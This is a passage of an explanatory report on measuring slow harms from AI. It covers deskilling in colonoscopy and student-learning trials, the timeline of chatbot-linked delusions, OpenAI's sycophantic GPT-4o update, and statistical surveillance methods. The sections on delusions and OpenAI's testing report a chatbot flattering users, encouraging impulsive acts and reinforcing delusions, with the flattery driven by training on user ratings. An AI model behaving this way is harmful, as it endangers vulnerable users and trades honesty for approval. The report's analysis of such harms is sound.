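This observational study had no comparison centres that never got AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that busier, more tired doctors might have missed more. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

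The mix of patients may have changed too. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the extra colonoscopies mainly to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

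On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% rate without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look helpful in trials partly because it makes doctors worse on the days without it. But the rate fell on both kinds of day, which would also happen if the new patients simply had fewer adenomas.

Even a real drop might not be a loss of skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter to the journal that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably handles one part. The Polish team replied that its study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reasonably calls the finding an early signal.

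Later evidence has not confirmed the signal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
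|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, but it has a wide range of its own, and the two studies counted different growths.

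Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. AI might therefore weaken doctors' attention only while they use it regularly. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, is evidence against that explanation. It covers three years at a hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms, and detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study took place at a single centre and that its research team included developers of the AI system.

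The adenoma detection rate is itself a surrogate for bowel cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop the cancer later, but researchers established that link before AI was common. AI may raise the rate partly by finding tiny growths that would rarely have become dangerous, so the same increase might prevent fewer cancers than it would without AI. According to Zhou, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on AI assistance in 2025 because the evidence on cancer and deaths was too uncertain.

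### What students learn when AI helps them practise

Randomised trials give stronger evidence on learning, but most measure skills people fail to gain rather than skills they lose. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI help with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, students practised it, and then everyone took an exam without help.

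The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only books and notes, some had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and some had a tutor version of the chatbot. Teachers had supplied the tutor version with correct solutions, and it gave hints instead of answers.

| | Practice score compared with books only | Unaided exam score compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
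| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17% fall is about 5 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of 32. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the margin of error puts the true fall between roughly 1 and 10 points. Many students asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer, which it got right only about half the time. Its mistakes don't seem to explain most of the harm, because students did not do clearly worse on exam questions that matched the practice problems where its reasoning most often failed. More likely, they learned less because they hadn't worked through the problems.

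Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and students with the tutor version wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. A company that asked users whether its product was harming their skills would have missed the problem. Practice scores would have been an even more misleading surrogate, because they rose while learning fell.

The exam came straight after practice, so it couldn't measure whether the gap lasted. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, called for much more work on long-term learning in an interview for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026).

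### Replications and a contrary result

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults after 10 to 15 minutes. Participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked without it.

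Much of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded weak participants. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a test before AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), which was still statistically significant.

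People who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference is weaker evidence than the comparison between the randomised groups. They also lost no money by giving up, and some may just have been annoyed when the assistant was removed.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit instead. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. Those with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

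The trials may disagree because people used AI differently. The undergraduates most often asked it to explain concepts, and those with AI spent a larger share of their time reading and searching. A few had AI write for them, and their first essays were better, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were not. This group had only about seven people, assuming half the students were allowed AI.

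The benefit shrank by almost half in seven days, so a test on the first day would have poorly predicted the size of the effect even a week later. For surrogates, that change matters as much as the direction of the effect. A harm measured straight after practice could fade just as quickly, or it could grow as students fall behind on later topics that depend on earlier ones.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, analysing millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It found that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the study relied on differences in how easily AI could help with a problem and whether anyone was supervising the student. The result is consistent with the Turkish trial, but other changes in how students worked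 could have contributed.

Together, these studies make it likely that people learn less when AI does the work for them. They don't show that experienced workers lose skills they already have. To find out, an employer could give some teams an AI tool later than others and test how well all staff work without AI before the first teams get it, three months later and every year after that. The results would also show how well any loss at three months predicts later loss.

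### Possible early markers of psychological harm

Psychological harms have no equivalent of the unaided test, but several short-term changes might be early signs of them. The table is based on the review by Diel and colleagues and the trials of chatbot use and mood.

| Possible marker | Evidence of a link with chatbot use | Evidence that it predicts later harm in chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | Teenagers' forum posts about companion chatbots | None in the review |
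| Less time with other people | People met others more during two weeks without AI | None in the review |
| Failed attempts to cut down | Forum posts describing withdrawal and relapse | One study of overall dependence, which found no link |
| Growing certainty in a false belief | Case reports and transcripts | None in the review |

Hardly anyone has followed chatbot users for long enough to fill the gaps in the last column. Diel and colleagues classed only one of the articles on dependence as a longitudinal correlational study.

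That study surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. If this holds up, a high dependence score may identify young people who are already struggling rather than those a chatbot will harm. But two surveys can't rule out a harm that takes longer to appear, and the study measured dependence as a whole rather than failed attempts to cut down.

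It is still worth asking users whether they have tried and failed to stop using a chatbot, because the answer separates people who like it from people who can't stop. Many dependence scales are adapted from scales for social media or smartphones, and Diel and colleagues warn that some may mix emotional dependence with practical reliance. A programmer who would struggle to work without AI could score high without feeling attached to it.

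Sleep and time with other people have better support as early measures, though it comes from research outside AI. Long-term studies have linked insomnia to later depression, and social isolation to earlier death. Applying those figures directly to chatbot users would be risky, for the same reason that old exam records may not fit students who use AI. Someone who stays up until three talking to a chatbot may differ from someone who lies awake with worry. Sleep loss can also be an early symptom of mania, so it may show that an illness has begun rather than that the chatbot is causing one.

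Certainty in a false belief is the measurement closest to the harm, since firm conviction is part of what makes a belief a delusion. Each week, researchers could ask people to rate their certainty from 0 to 100 and say whether they would accept any evidence against the belief. A steady rise from 40 to 95 would be more informative than a single high score, because many healthy people are certain of false things. The right people to ask would be hard to find, because few users will develop delusions and those who do may not doubt the belief.

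To test these markers, researchers need to measure them in both users and non-users, then follow everyone's health for several years. They should check whether users and non-users with the same marker scores become ill at the same rate. If users become ill more often, the marker is missing part of the harm. A study that began in 2027 could report two-year results in 2029, and researchers could use them to judge later products that affect people in similar ways.

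## How quickly was the link between chatbots and delusions noticed?

Delusions were the first suspected harm of chatbots to draw wide attention, so the order of the warnings shows how quickly each source of evidence produced one. In August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT came out, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested in a journal editorial that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had tried chatbots himself and had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He had no cases as evidence, and he called the original concern speculation in his 2025 editorial *Chatbots and delusions*.

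### From a guess to a rate

Chatbot users, and especially their relatives, then began writing to Østergaard. In August 2024, two clinicians in Southampton published a conference abstract, *Do AI Chatbots Incite Harmful Behaviours in Mental Health Patients?* (Patel and Hussain, 2024), that mentioned "increasing cases" of AI influencing vulnerable patients for the worse. It gave no numbers and described no patients, so nobody could check the claim.

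Bergson and colleagues found 28 Vanderbilt patients in whom chatbot use seemed to worsen psychosis. Doctors had documented this in four of them before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but nobody searched the records for such cases until 2026.

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a flood of emails from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The writers felt that it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it, as Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in a *New York Times* investigation later that year. The emails were a warning, but they were easy to misread because the writers were delighted with the product. The emails arrived at least ten months after the four early Vanderbilt cases, so detection took at least that long.

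The press followed on 4 May 2025, when *Rolling Stone* described a Reddit thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis". According to the extract in Mind Matters, a teacher had written that her partner believed ChatGPT gave him "the answers to the universe", and many of the replies described similar changes in loved ones. Tangermann covered the same story for the website Futurism in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, so early articles did not always report new cases.

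By late July, Østergaard had written a follow-up editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025). The first detailed clinical report of delusions that a chatbot had encouraged seems to be *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), published at the end of the year.

| Date | Source | What it added | Months after GPT-4o's release |
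|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Østergaard's first editorial | A hypothesis, without cases | 9 before |
| August 2024 | Patel and Hussain | Clinicians' impressions, without details | 3 |
| March 2025 | Emails to OpenAI | Users' own accounts | 10 |
| May 2025 | *Rolling Stone* | Relatives' accounts | 12 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | A weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania | 17 |
| November 2025 | Danish record search | 38 patients with possible harm of several kinds | 18 |
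| Late 2025 | Pierre and colleagues | An examined patient and her chat logs | 18 to 19 |
| October 2026 | Vanderbilt record search | 28 patients with psychosis | 29 |

Doctors usually publish cases of a drug's side effects long before anyone has measured how often they occur. With chatbots, OpenAI published a rate before the first detailed clinical report appeared, because the company already had the conversations, while doctors had to treat a patient, read her chat logs and publish a paper in a journal.

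OpenAI could have produced a rate sooner. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or distress. But that August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" mental health and personal use for about a year, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI had begun studying emotional attachment with MIT in autumn 2024, though that study didn't measure delusions.

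### What OpenAI's tests missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had run its usual checks on the update before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
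|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious use, plus topics such as suicide | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers found it slightly "off" |

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. In one such test of ChatGPT, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and flattered users excessively.

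OpenAI released the update despite these objections because users had responded well to it, and later called this "the wrong call". Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its written guidelines discouraged the behaviour and its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

The user ratings had also helped cause the problem. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that score well on several measures, and for this update it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main measure that had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

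Flattery improved the scores on these measures, so they not only missed the harm but made the update look like a success. The staff testers noticed the flattery because they were judging the model's behaviour rather than whether people enjoyed it.

The A/B test could still have been useful if it had measured a different outcome, such as signs of psychosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people get each version, and that in one week 70 people with the old version and 140 with the new one show such signs. If a classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags 100 people in each group, the totals are 170 and 240. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests. In a real test, the difference would probably be harder to detect, since few delusions are likely to develop within a week and OpenAI tested the update on only "a small number" of users.

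Users complained almost immediately after the release. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

People had quickly detected annoying flattery, but not delusions. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that Altman had described as too sycophantic. It kept that version partly because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

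Later, in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, because the update was producing more content flags. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* describes this as apparently the first rollback of its kind.

### Do the dates point to GPT-4o?

Of the 185 accounts from the Human Line Project, 86 included the month the harm began. Morrin and colleagues found that these dates clustered between April and September 2025, which seems to fit the timing of the sycophantic update.

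The update can't explain a six-month cluster, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. The March version is a more likely cause, since people used it for much longer. But in April OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats, so a false belief could carry over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects using onset dates.

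Growth in use must explain some of the cases, since ChatGPT went from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 800 million by the autumn. But if the risk per user had stayed the same, growth would have produced even more cases in the last three months of the year, so it can't explain a peak in the middle of the year.

People submitted their accounts between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, and that period might explain the peak in onsets. Suppose the same number of people fell ill every month, and each reported it one to six months later, with every delay equally likely. Everyone who fell ill in July would report within that period, but only half of those who fell ill in April or October would. About 75% of the accounts would then have onsets between April and September, even though the risk never changed. Real delays probably varied more, which would flatten the peak.

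Press attention could also make recent cases more likely to be reported than earlier ones. A woman whose husband became deluded in May 2025 might read about a similar case in June and report his. If he had fallen ill a year earlier, she might never have connected his delusions with ChatGPT.

The Vanderbilt dates are no more conclusive, even though 24 of the 28 cases were documented after GPT-4o's release. If average chatbot use was five times as high after the release as before it, which is plausible given ChatGPT's growth, about 24 of the 28 cases would fall after the release even with a constant risk per user.

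The period after the release also includes about eight months in which GPT-5 was the default model. Bergson and colleagues found ChatGPT named in only 15 of the 28 cases, so some of the other patients may never have used GPT-4o. Doctors' growing awareness of chatbots would also push the recorded dates later.

OpenAI has better data for testing its own models. If it still has conversations from early 2025, it could run the same classifier over all of them and compare the same users before and after each update. This would show whether signs of delusion became more common with a particular version. It could also compare people who had memory switched on with similar people who didn't. Neither comparison would show whether more people became ill.

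### Has anyone shown cause?

Pierre and colleagues' case shows how hard it is to establish whether a chatbot caused a delusion, even with a medical examination and complete chat logs. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but it also told her "You're not crazy" and "You're at the edge of something". She was in a psychiatric hospital within hours.

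Her delusions cleared with treatment and returned three months later, after she had gone back to ChatGPT. The timing could implicate the chatbot, just as a rash that returns when a patient restarts a drug can implicate the drug, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic medicine, restarted a stimulant and lost sleep again. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time her delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped form her first delusions, but acknowledge that her other risk factors could have contributed.

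Other evidence makes a causal link more plausible. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which constant agreement can mislead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly. Østergaard tested ChatGPT in 2025 by pretending to be in an elated, possibly manic state. It praised him, drafted a flirtatious message to a waitress and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency based on the movements of the planets. He admitted that his prompts may have steered its replies. The model and the test help explain how a chatbot could worsen an illness, but neither involved a patient.

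*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Østergaard is "quite certain" that they do, but he told Aarhus University that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" without empirical tests. Judging from the logs, chatbots probably reinforce some people's delusions, but it is much less clear whether those people would have become ill anyway.

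The March 2025 emails were the first usable warning because they described specific experiences and reached people who could change the product. People outside OpenAI probably got their first usable warning from the *Rolling Stone* article in May. OpenAI published the first rate in October, but it measured signs of illness rather than harm from chatbots.

That rate also came too late to serve as a baseline. OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and it has not published a comparable figure for the months when the sycophantic versions were in use. In mid-October, Altman said the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). Without an earlier rate, outsiders could not check whether the problem had become less common.

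### Why slower harms would take longer

OpenAI took longer to measure emotional dependence than delusions, which are more striking. In 2020, OpenAI employees were already worried about Replika, which then used the company's technology. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

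OpenAI began its first study of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 2024, and in October 2025 it published an estimate of how many showed heightened attachment. That estimate came about five years after the early concern about dependence, compared with a little over two years for delusions. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT did not exist in 2020 and the early concern about dependence was about another company's app.

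In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues list compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can develop even when a chatbot writes nothing obviously unsafe. These changes may come before a crisis, but many people who have them will never have one. Relatives are less likely to post about them than about a husband who thinks he is the messiah. Skill loss would be even easier to miss, because a user who is losing skills may be satisfied and come back every day, which companies usually count as success.

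Companies could look for such harms before anyone complains, starting with hypotheses like Østergaard's. A company worried about dependence could use its A/B tests to measure how often users try and fail to cut down, and keep following both groups after choosing which version to release. Planned follow-up matters because a slow harm can first appear after the model that caused it has been replaced. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for about 15 months. If it had caused a harm that took two years to appear, the first cases would have appeared in May 2026, nine months after GPT-5 replaced it.

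## How should false alarms be weighed against late detection?

When the emails from enthralled ChatGPT users reached OpenAI in March 2025, the company could have changed the model at once or waited to learn more, and either choice could have been a mistake. A false alarm occurs when someone acts on a signal but the product is not causing the harm. If the product is causing it, waiting lets more people get hurt. While the evidence is poor, the right time to act depends partly on how much harm each mistake would do.

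### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *D* the cost of waiting if it is, and *F* the cost of acting if it isn't. The expected cost of waiting is pD, and the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + D)

If D is nine times F, the threshold is 10%. A regulator who acts on a 15% suspicion will usually be wrong, but will still do less damage on average than one who waits. A false alarm about DES would have done almost no harm because the drug did not work, and many patients on rofecoxib could have switched to another painkiller. A fairly weak suspicion would therefore have justified acting on either drug.

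D includes only the harm that a step would prevent, minus the cost of the step when the harm is real, so each possible step has its own D and F. The costs below are invented.

| | Warning | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Net harm prevented if the harm is real (D) | 30 | 100 |
| Cost if it is not (F) | 2 | 100 |
| Threshold for acting | 6% | 50% |

The warning prevents less harm than withdrawal, but it has so little downside that a 6% probability of harm justifies it. Passing the threshold shows only that a step is better than doing nothing. At a probability of 55%, withdrawal passes its threshold, but the warning still has the larger expected benefit (about 16 against 10). Withdrawal becomes the better choice only above about 58%.

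Sometimes it is better to wait for more evidence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the product is harmful, and that withdrawing a safe product or leaving a harmful one on the market would each cause a loss of 100. Withdrawing the product now has an expected loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40. If a three-month study would settle the question, and a tenth of the harm would occur in the meantime, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the study would take two years and four-fifths of the harm would occur first, the expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × 80 = 48, so it is better to withdraw the product now. A company can also issue a warning while the study runs. Waiting for a study is not worthwhile if none of its possible results would change the decision.

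### What happens when someone checks every month

A company that tests for a harm every month will eventually get an alarming result by chance. With 24 independent monthly tests at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%

If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, the results overlap and the probability falls to roughly one in four, which is still five times the 5% the researchers thought they were accepting.

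Factories have long used a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart for this problem. Each week, the company calculates how far the number of cases is above the expected number, measured in standard deviations (*z*). It then updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The allowance *k*, often 0.5, keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating, and the total can't fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes a limit, *h*. With a limit of 4, weekly results of 0.2, 1.4, 1.3, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.5 produce totals of 0, 0.9, 1.7, 2.8, 3.5 and 4.5, so the alarm sounds in week six, even though no single week would have stood out alone.

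Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. The averages below assume that weekly results are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Limit (h) | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 years | 6.4 weeks |
| 4 | 6.5 years | 8.4 weeks |
| 5 | 18 years | 10.4 weeks |

Each extra two weeks of delay cuts the rate of false alarms by almost two-thirds. That is worth the wait if the harm affects a few people a week, but it may not be if the harm affects thousands.

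Vaccine researchers use a related method. The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink analyses health records from several American health plans every week. It first used a sequential probability ratio test, which compares no increase in risk with an increase of a specific size. Researchers choose that size in advance, and according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an account of the project, their choice could lead to opposite conclusions about the same vaccine. If they expect 100 cases and find 120, a test for a 20% increase supports an increase, while a test for a doubling favours no increase.

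The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximised version of the test, MaxSPRT, which estimates the size of the increase from the data. If *c* is the number of cases so far and *μ* is the number expected without any effect, the test calculates

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

whenever c is larger than μ. A signal occurs when this figure, the log-likelihood ratio, reaches a critical value. Researchers set the critical value so that the risk of a false signal is 5% over the whole period of surveillance.

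Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, published exact critical values for the test statistic. If surveillance ends once 20 cases would be expected, and a signal requires at least three cases, the critical value is 3.29. If researchers expect five cases so far, observing eleven gives a statistic of 2.67 and observing twelve gives 3.51, so the twelfth case triggers the signal. Continuous testing therefore requires two more cases than a single test at the 5% level, which would have needed only ten.

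Small increases in risk take far longer to find.

| Expected cases when surveillance ends | Chance of detecting a 50% higher risk | Chance of detecting a doubled risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 51% |
| 20 | 49% | 94% |
| 50 | 83% | Almost 100% |

If two cases a month would occur without the product, the last row represents 25 months of surveillance. On average, a signal would come after about four months if the risk had doubled and after about ten if it had risen by half.

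Waiting for a few cases before allowing a signal need not weaken or delay detection. For the settings in the middle row, Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three cases, rather than allowing a signal on the first, slightly raised the chance of detecting a doubled risk and shortened the average wait by about 5%. Not signaling on the first one or two cases allows a lower critical value later.

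Over three years, the Datalink produced ten signals. One led to a change in national policy, apparently the finding that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with separate injections. The other nine were false alarms with causes such as data errors, confounding or changes in how doctors coded illnesses. Investigators dismissed most of them fairly quickly, so they were a small burden. A system can therefore be good even if nine in ten of its signals are wrong, provided that somebody investigates before restricting anything.

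Neither method corrects for a wrong estimate of the expected cases. If the true background rate is 20% higher than researchers assumed, MaxSPRT will tend to signal a harm after about 200 expected cases even if the product is harmless. The Datalink had this kind of problem in early trials of its system. Health plans were getting better at recording seizures, which made a newer whooping cough vaccine look riskier than the older one when it was safer.

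For chatbots, a 20% error would be easy to make because doctors are becoming more likely to ask about AI, the mix of users is changing, and companies revise their classifiers. With hundreds of millions of users, 200 expected cases could accumulate within days. Researchers could estimate the error by running the same test on conditions that chatbots are very unlikely to cause, such as appendicitis. If appendicitis also seems to rise by 20% among users, a 20% rise in psychosis is weak evidence that chatbots cause it.

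### How common are false alarms?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner (2013) looked for cases in which governments had acted on health or environmental risks that later proved unreal. They collected 88 alleged examples by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted an example as genuine only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

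Only four of the 88 cases passed: the 1976 American swine flu vaccination programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a plant disease returned, which it did not. In about a third of the cases the risk was real. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for instance, but it did damage some high mountain forests. In another third, including the effects of long-term mobile phone use, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that led to no regulation, or cases where critics had considered only one of several risks.

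Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Critics see precaution as "a blunt instrument" that kills new technologies, according to a commentary from Cambridge Network. Hansen and Tickner's review doesn't settle that argument. Of the 88 examples they reviewed, 5% were genuine false alarms, but that share would rise to nearly 40% if every unsettled case eventually proved harmless. The examples also came largely from a few books by critics of regulation, so neither figure measures the share of all precautionary rules that were mistaken.

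The review's definition of a regulatory false alarm also excludes scares that cause damage without regulatory action. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, but the review does not count the scare because governments kept recommending the vaccine. An alarm about chatbots could likewise do much of its damage through the reactions of newspapers, parents and nervous companies.

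The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can follow from a reasonable decision. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain, and one died. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines for the whole population. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $3.9 billion. A 3.5% chance of a similar pandemic justified the expense if vaccination would have prevented that entire financial loss, or a 7% chance if it would have prevented half.

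The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine and some died as a result, but the financial calculation leaves out those deaths. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. Some officials thought distribution would then take too long. Storing it would have cost about as much, but nobody would have died from an unnecessary injection.

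### Did warnings about antidepressants backfire?

A warning can cause harm even when the risk is real. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 short trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo (Pies, 2026, *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*). Nobody in the trials died by suicide. That October the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults.

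The FDA's warning about antidepressants was meant to make doctors watch young patients more closely. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review led by Stephen Soumerai of Harvard, found 34 studies of what happened next and accepted 11 as sufficiently well designed. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients more, and it found no sign that they did. Visits to doctors for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%, according to The Hospitalist. Suicides and poisonings with psychiatric drugs then rose.

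In a spring 2026 Cato Institute article, Khan and colleagues counted 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults, and urged the FDA to move the antidepressant warning to a less prominent part of the label. They wrote that doctors avoided diagnosing depression because they feared lawsuits if a patient on antidepressants died.

Stone, Mosholder and Hammad (2026), two of whom had contributed research to the FDA's original deliberations, replied that summer in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning*. They first defended the signal. Khan and colleagues had said that the data were not statistically significant, but the children's trials showed 1.95 times the risk, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98. In later trials of adults, those under 25 had 2.3 times the odds of a suicide attempt when taking the drugs, while people aged 65 and over seemed to benefit.

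They also argued that the timing was wrong. Youth prescriptions fell by about 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007, returned to their 2004 level in 2011, and then kept rising. The table gives the same article's suicide rates for American girls, with 2004 set at 1.

| Age | 2003 | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 2.42 |
| 15–19 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1.54 |

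Stone and colleagues stress that the rate for the younger girls fell by 46% between 2004 and 2007, while fewer young people were getting the drugs. But 2004 was an unusually bad year, and the fall from 2003 was only about 5%. An influential 2007 study on the other side of the argument also relied on 2004, treating the jump from 2003 as evidence against the warning. The boxed warning came in October 2004, too late to have affected most of that year, although the FDA had issued milder advisories in 2003.

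The later years are harder to explain by a lack of treatment. Girls' suicide rates climbed steeply from about 2013, when more young people were taking antidepressants than before the warning. According to Psychiatric News, one study from Soumerai's group compared suicide rates from 2005 to 2017 with the trend from 1990 to 2002, treating 2003 and 2004 as a transition. This comparison is valid only if the 1990s trend would have continued for another 15 years without the warning.

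The evidence on suicide attempts is weak too. One widely reported study used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a proxy for attempts. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) cites critics who calculated that this measure catches only 40% of attempts and that about a third of the poisonings were not attempts. Antidepressant use in the study had changed by less than one percentage point.

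Even the fall in prescriptions has other possible causes. Stone and colleagues note that prescriptions fell in every age group up to 54, while several popular drugs lost their patents and manufacturers cut promotional spending by about 35%. Both sides also cite the decline in youth suicide in Europe. European labels are stricter than the American one because they advise against using the drugs for depression in under-18s, but Khan and colleagues reply in a later Cato Institute piece that Europe has no boxed warning.

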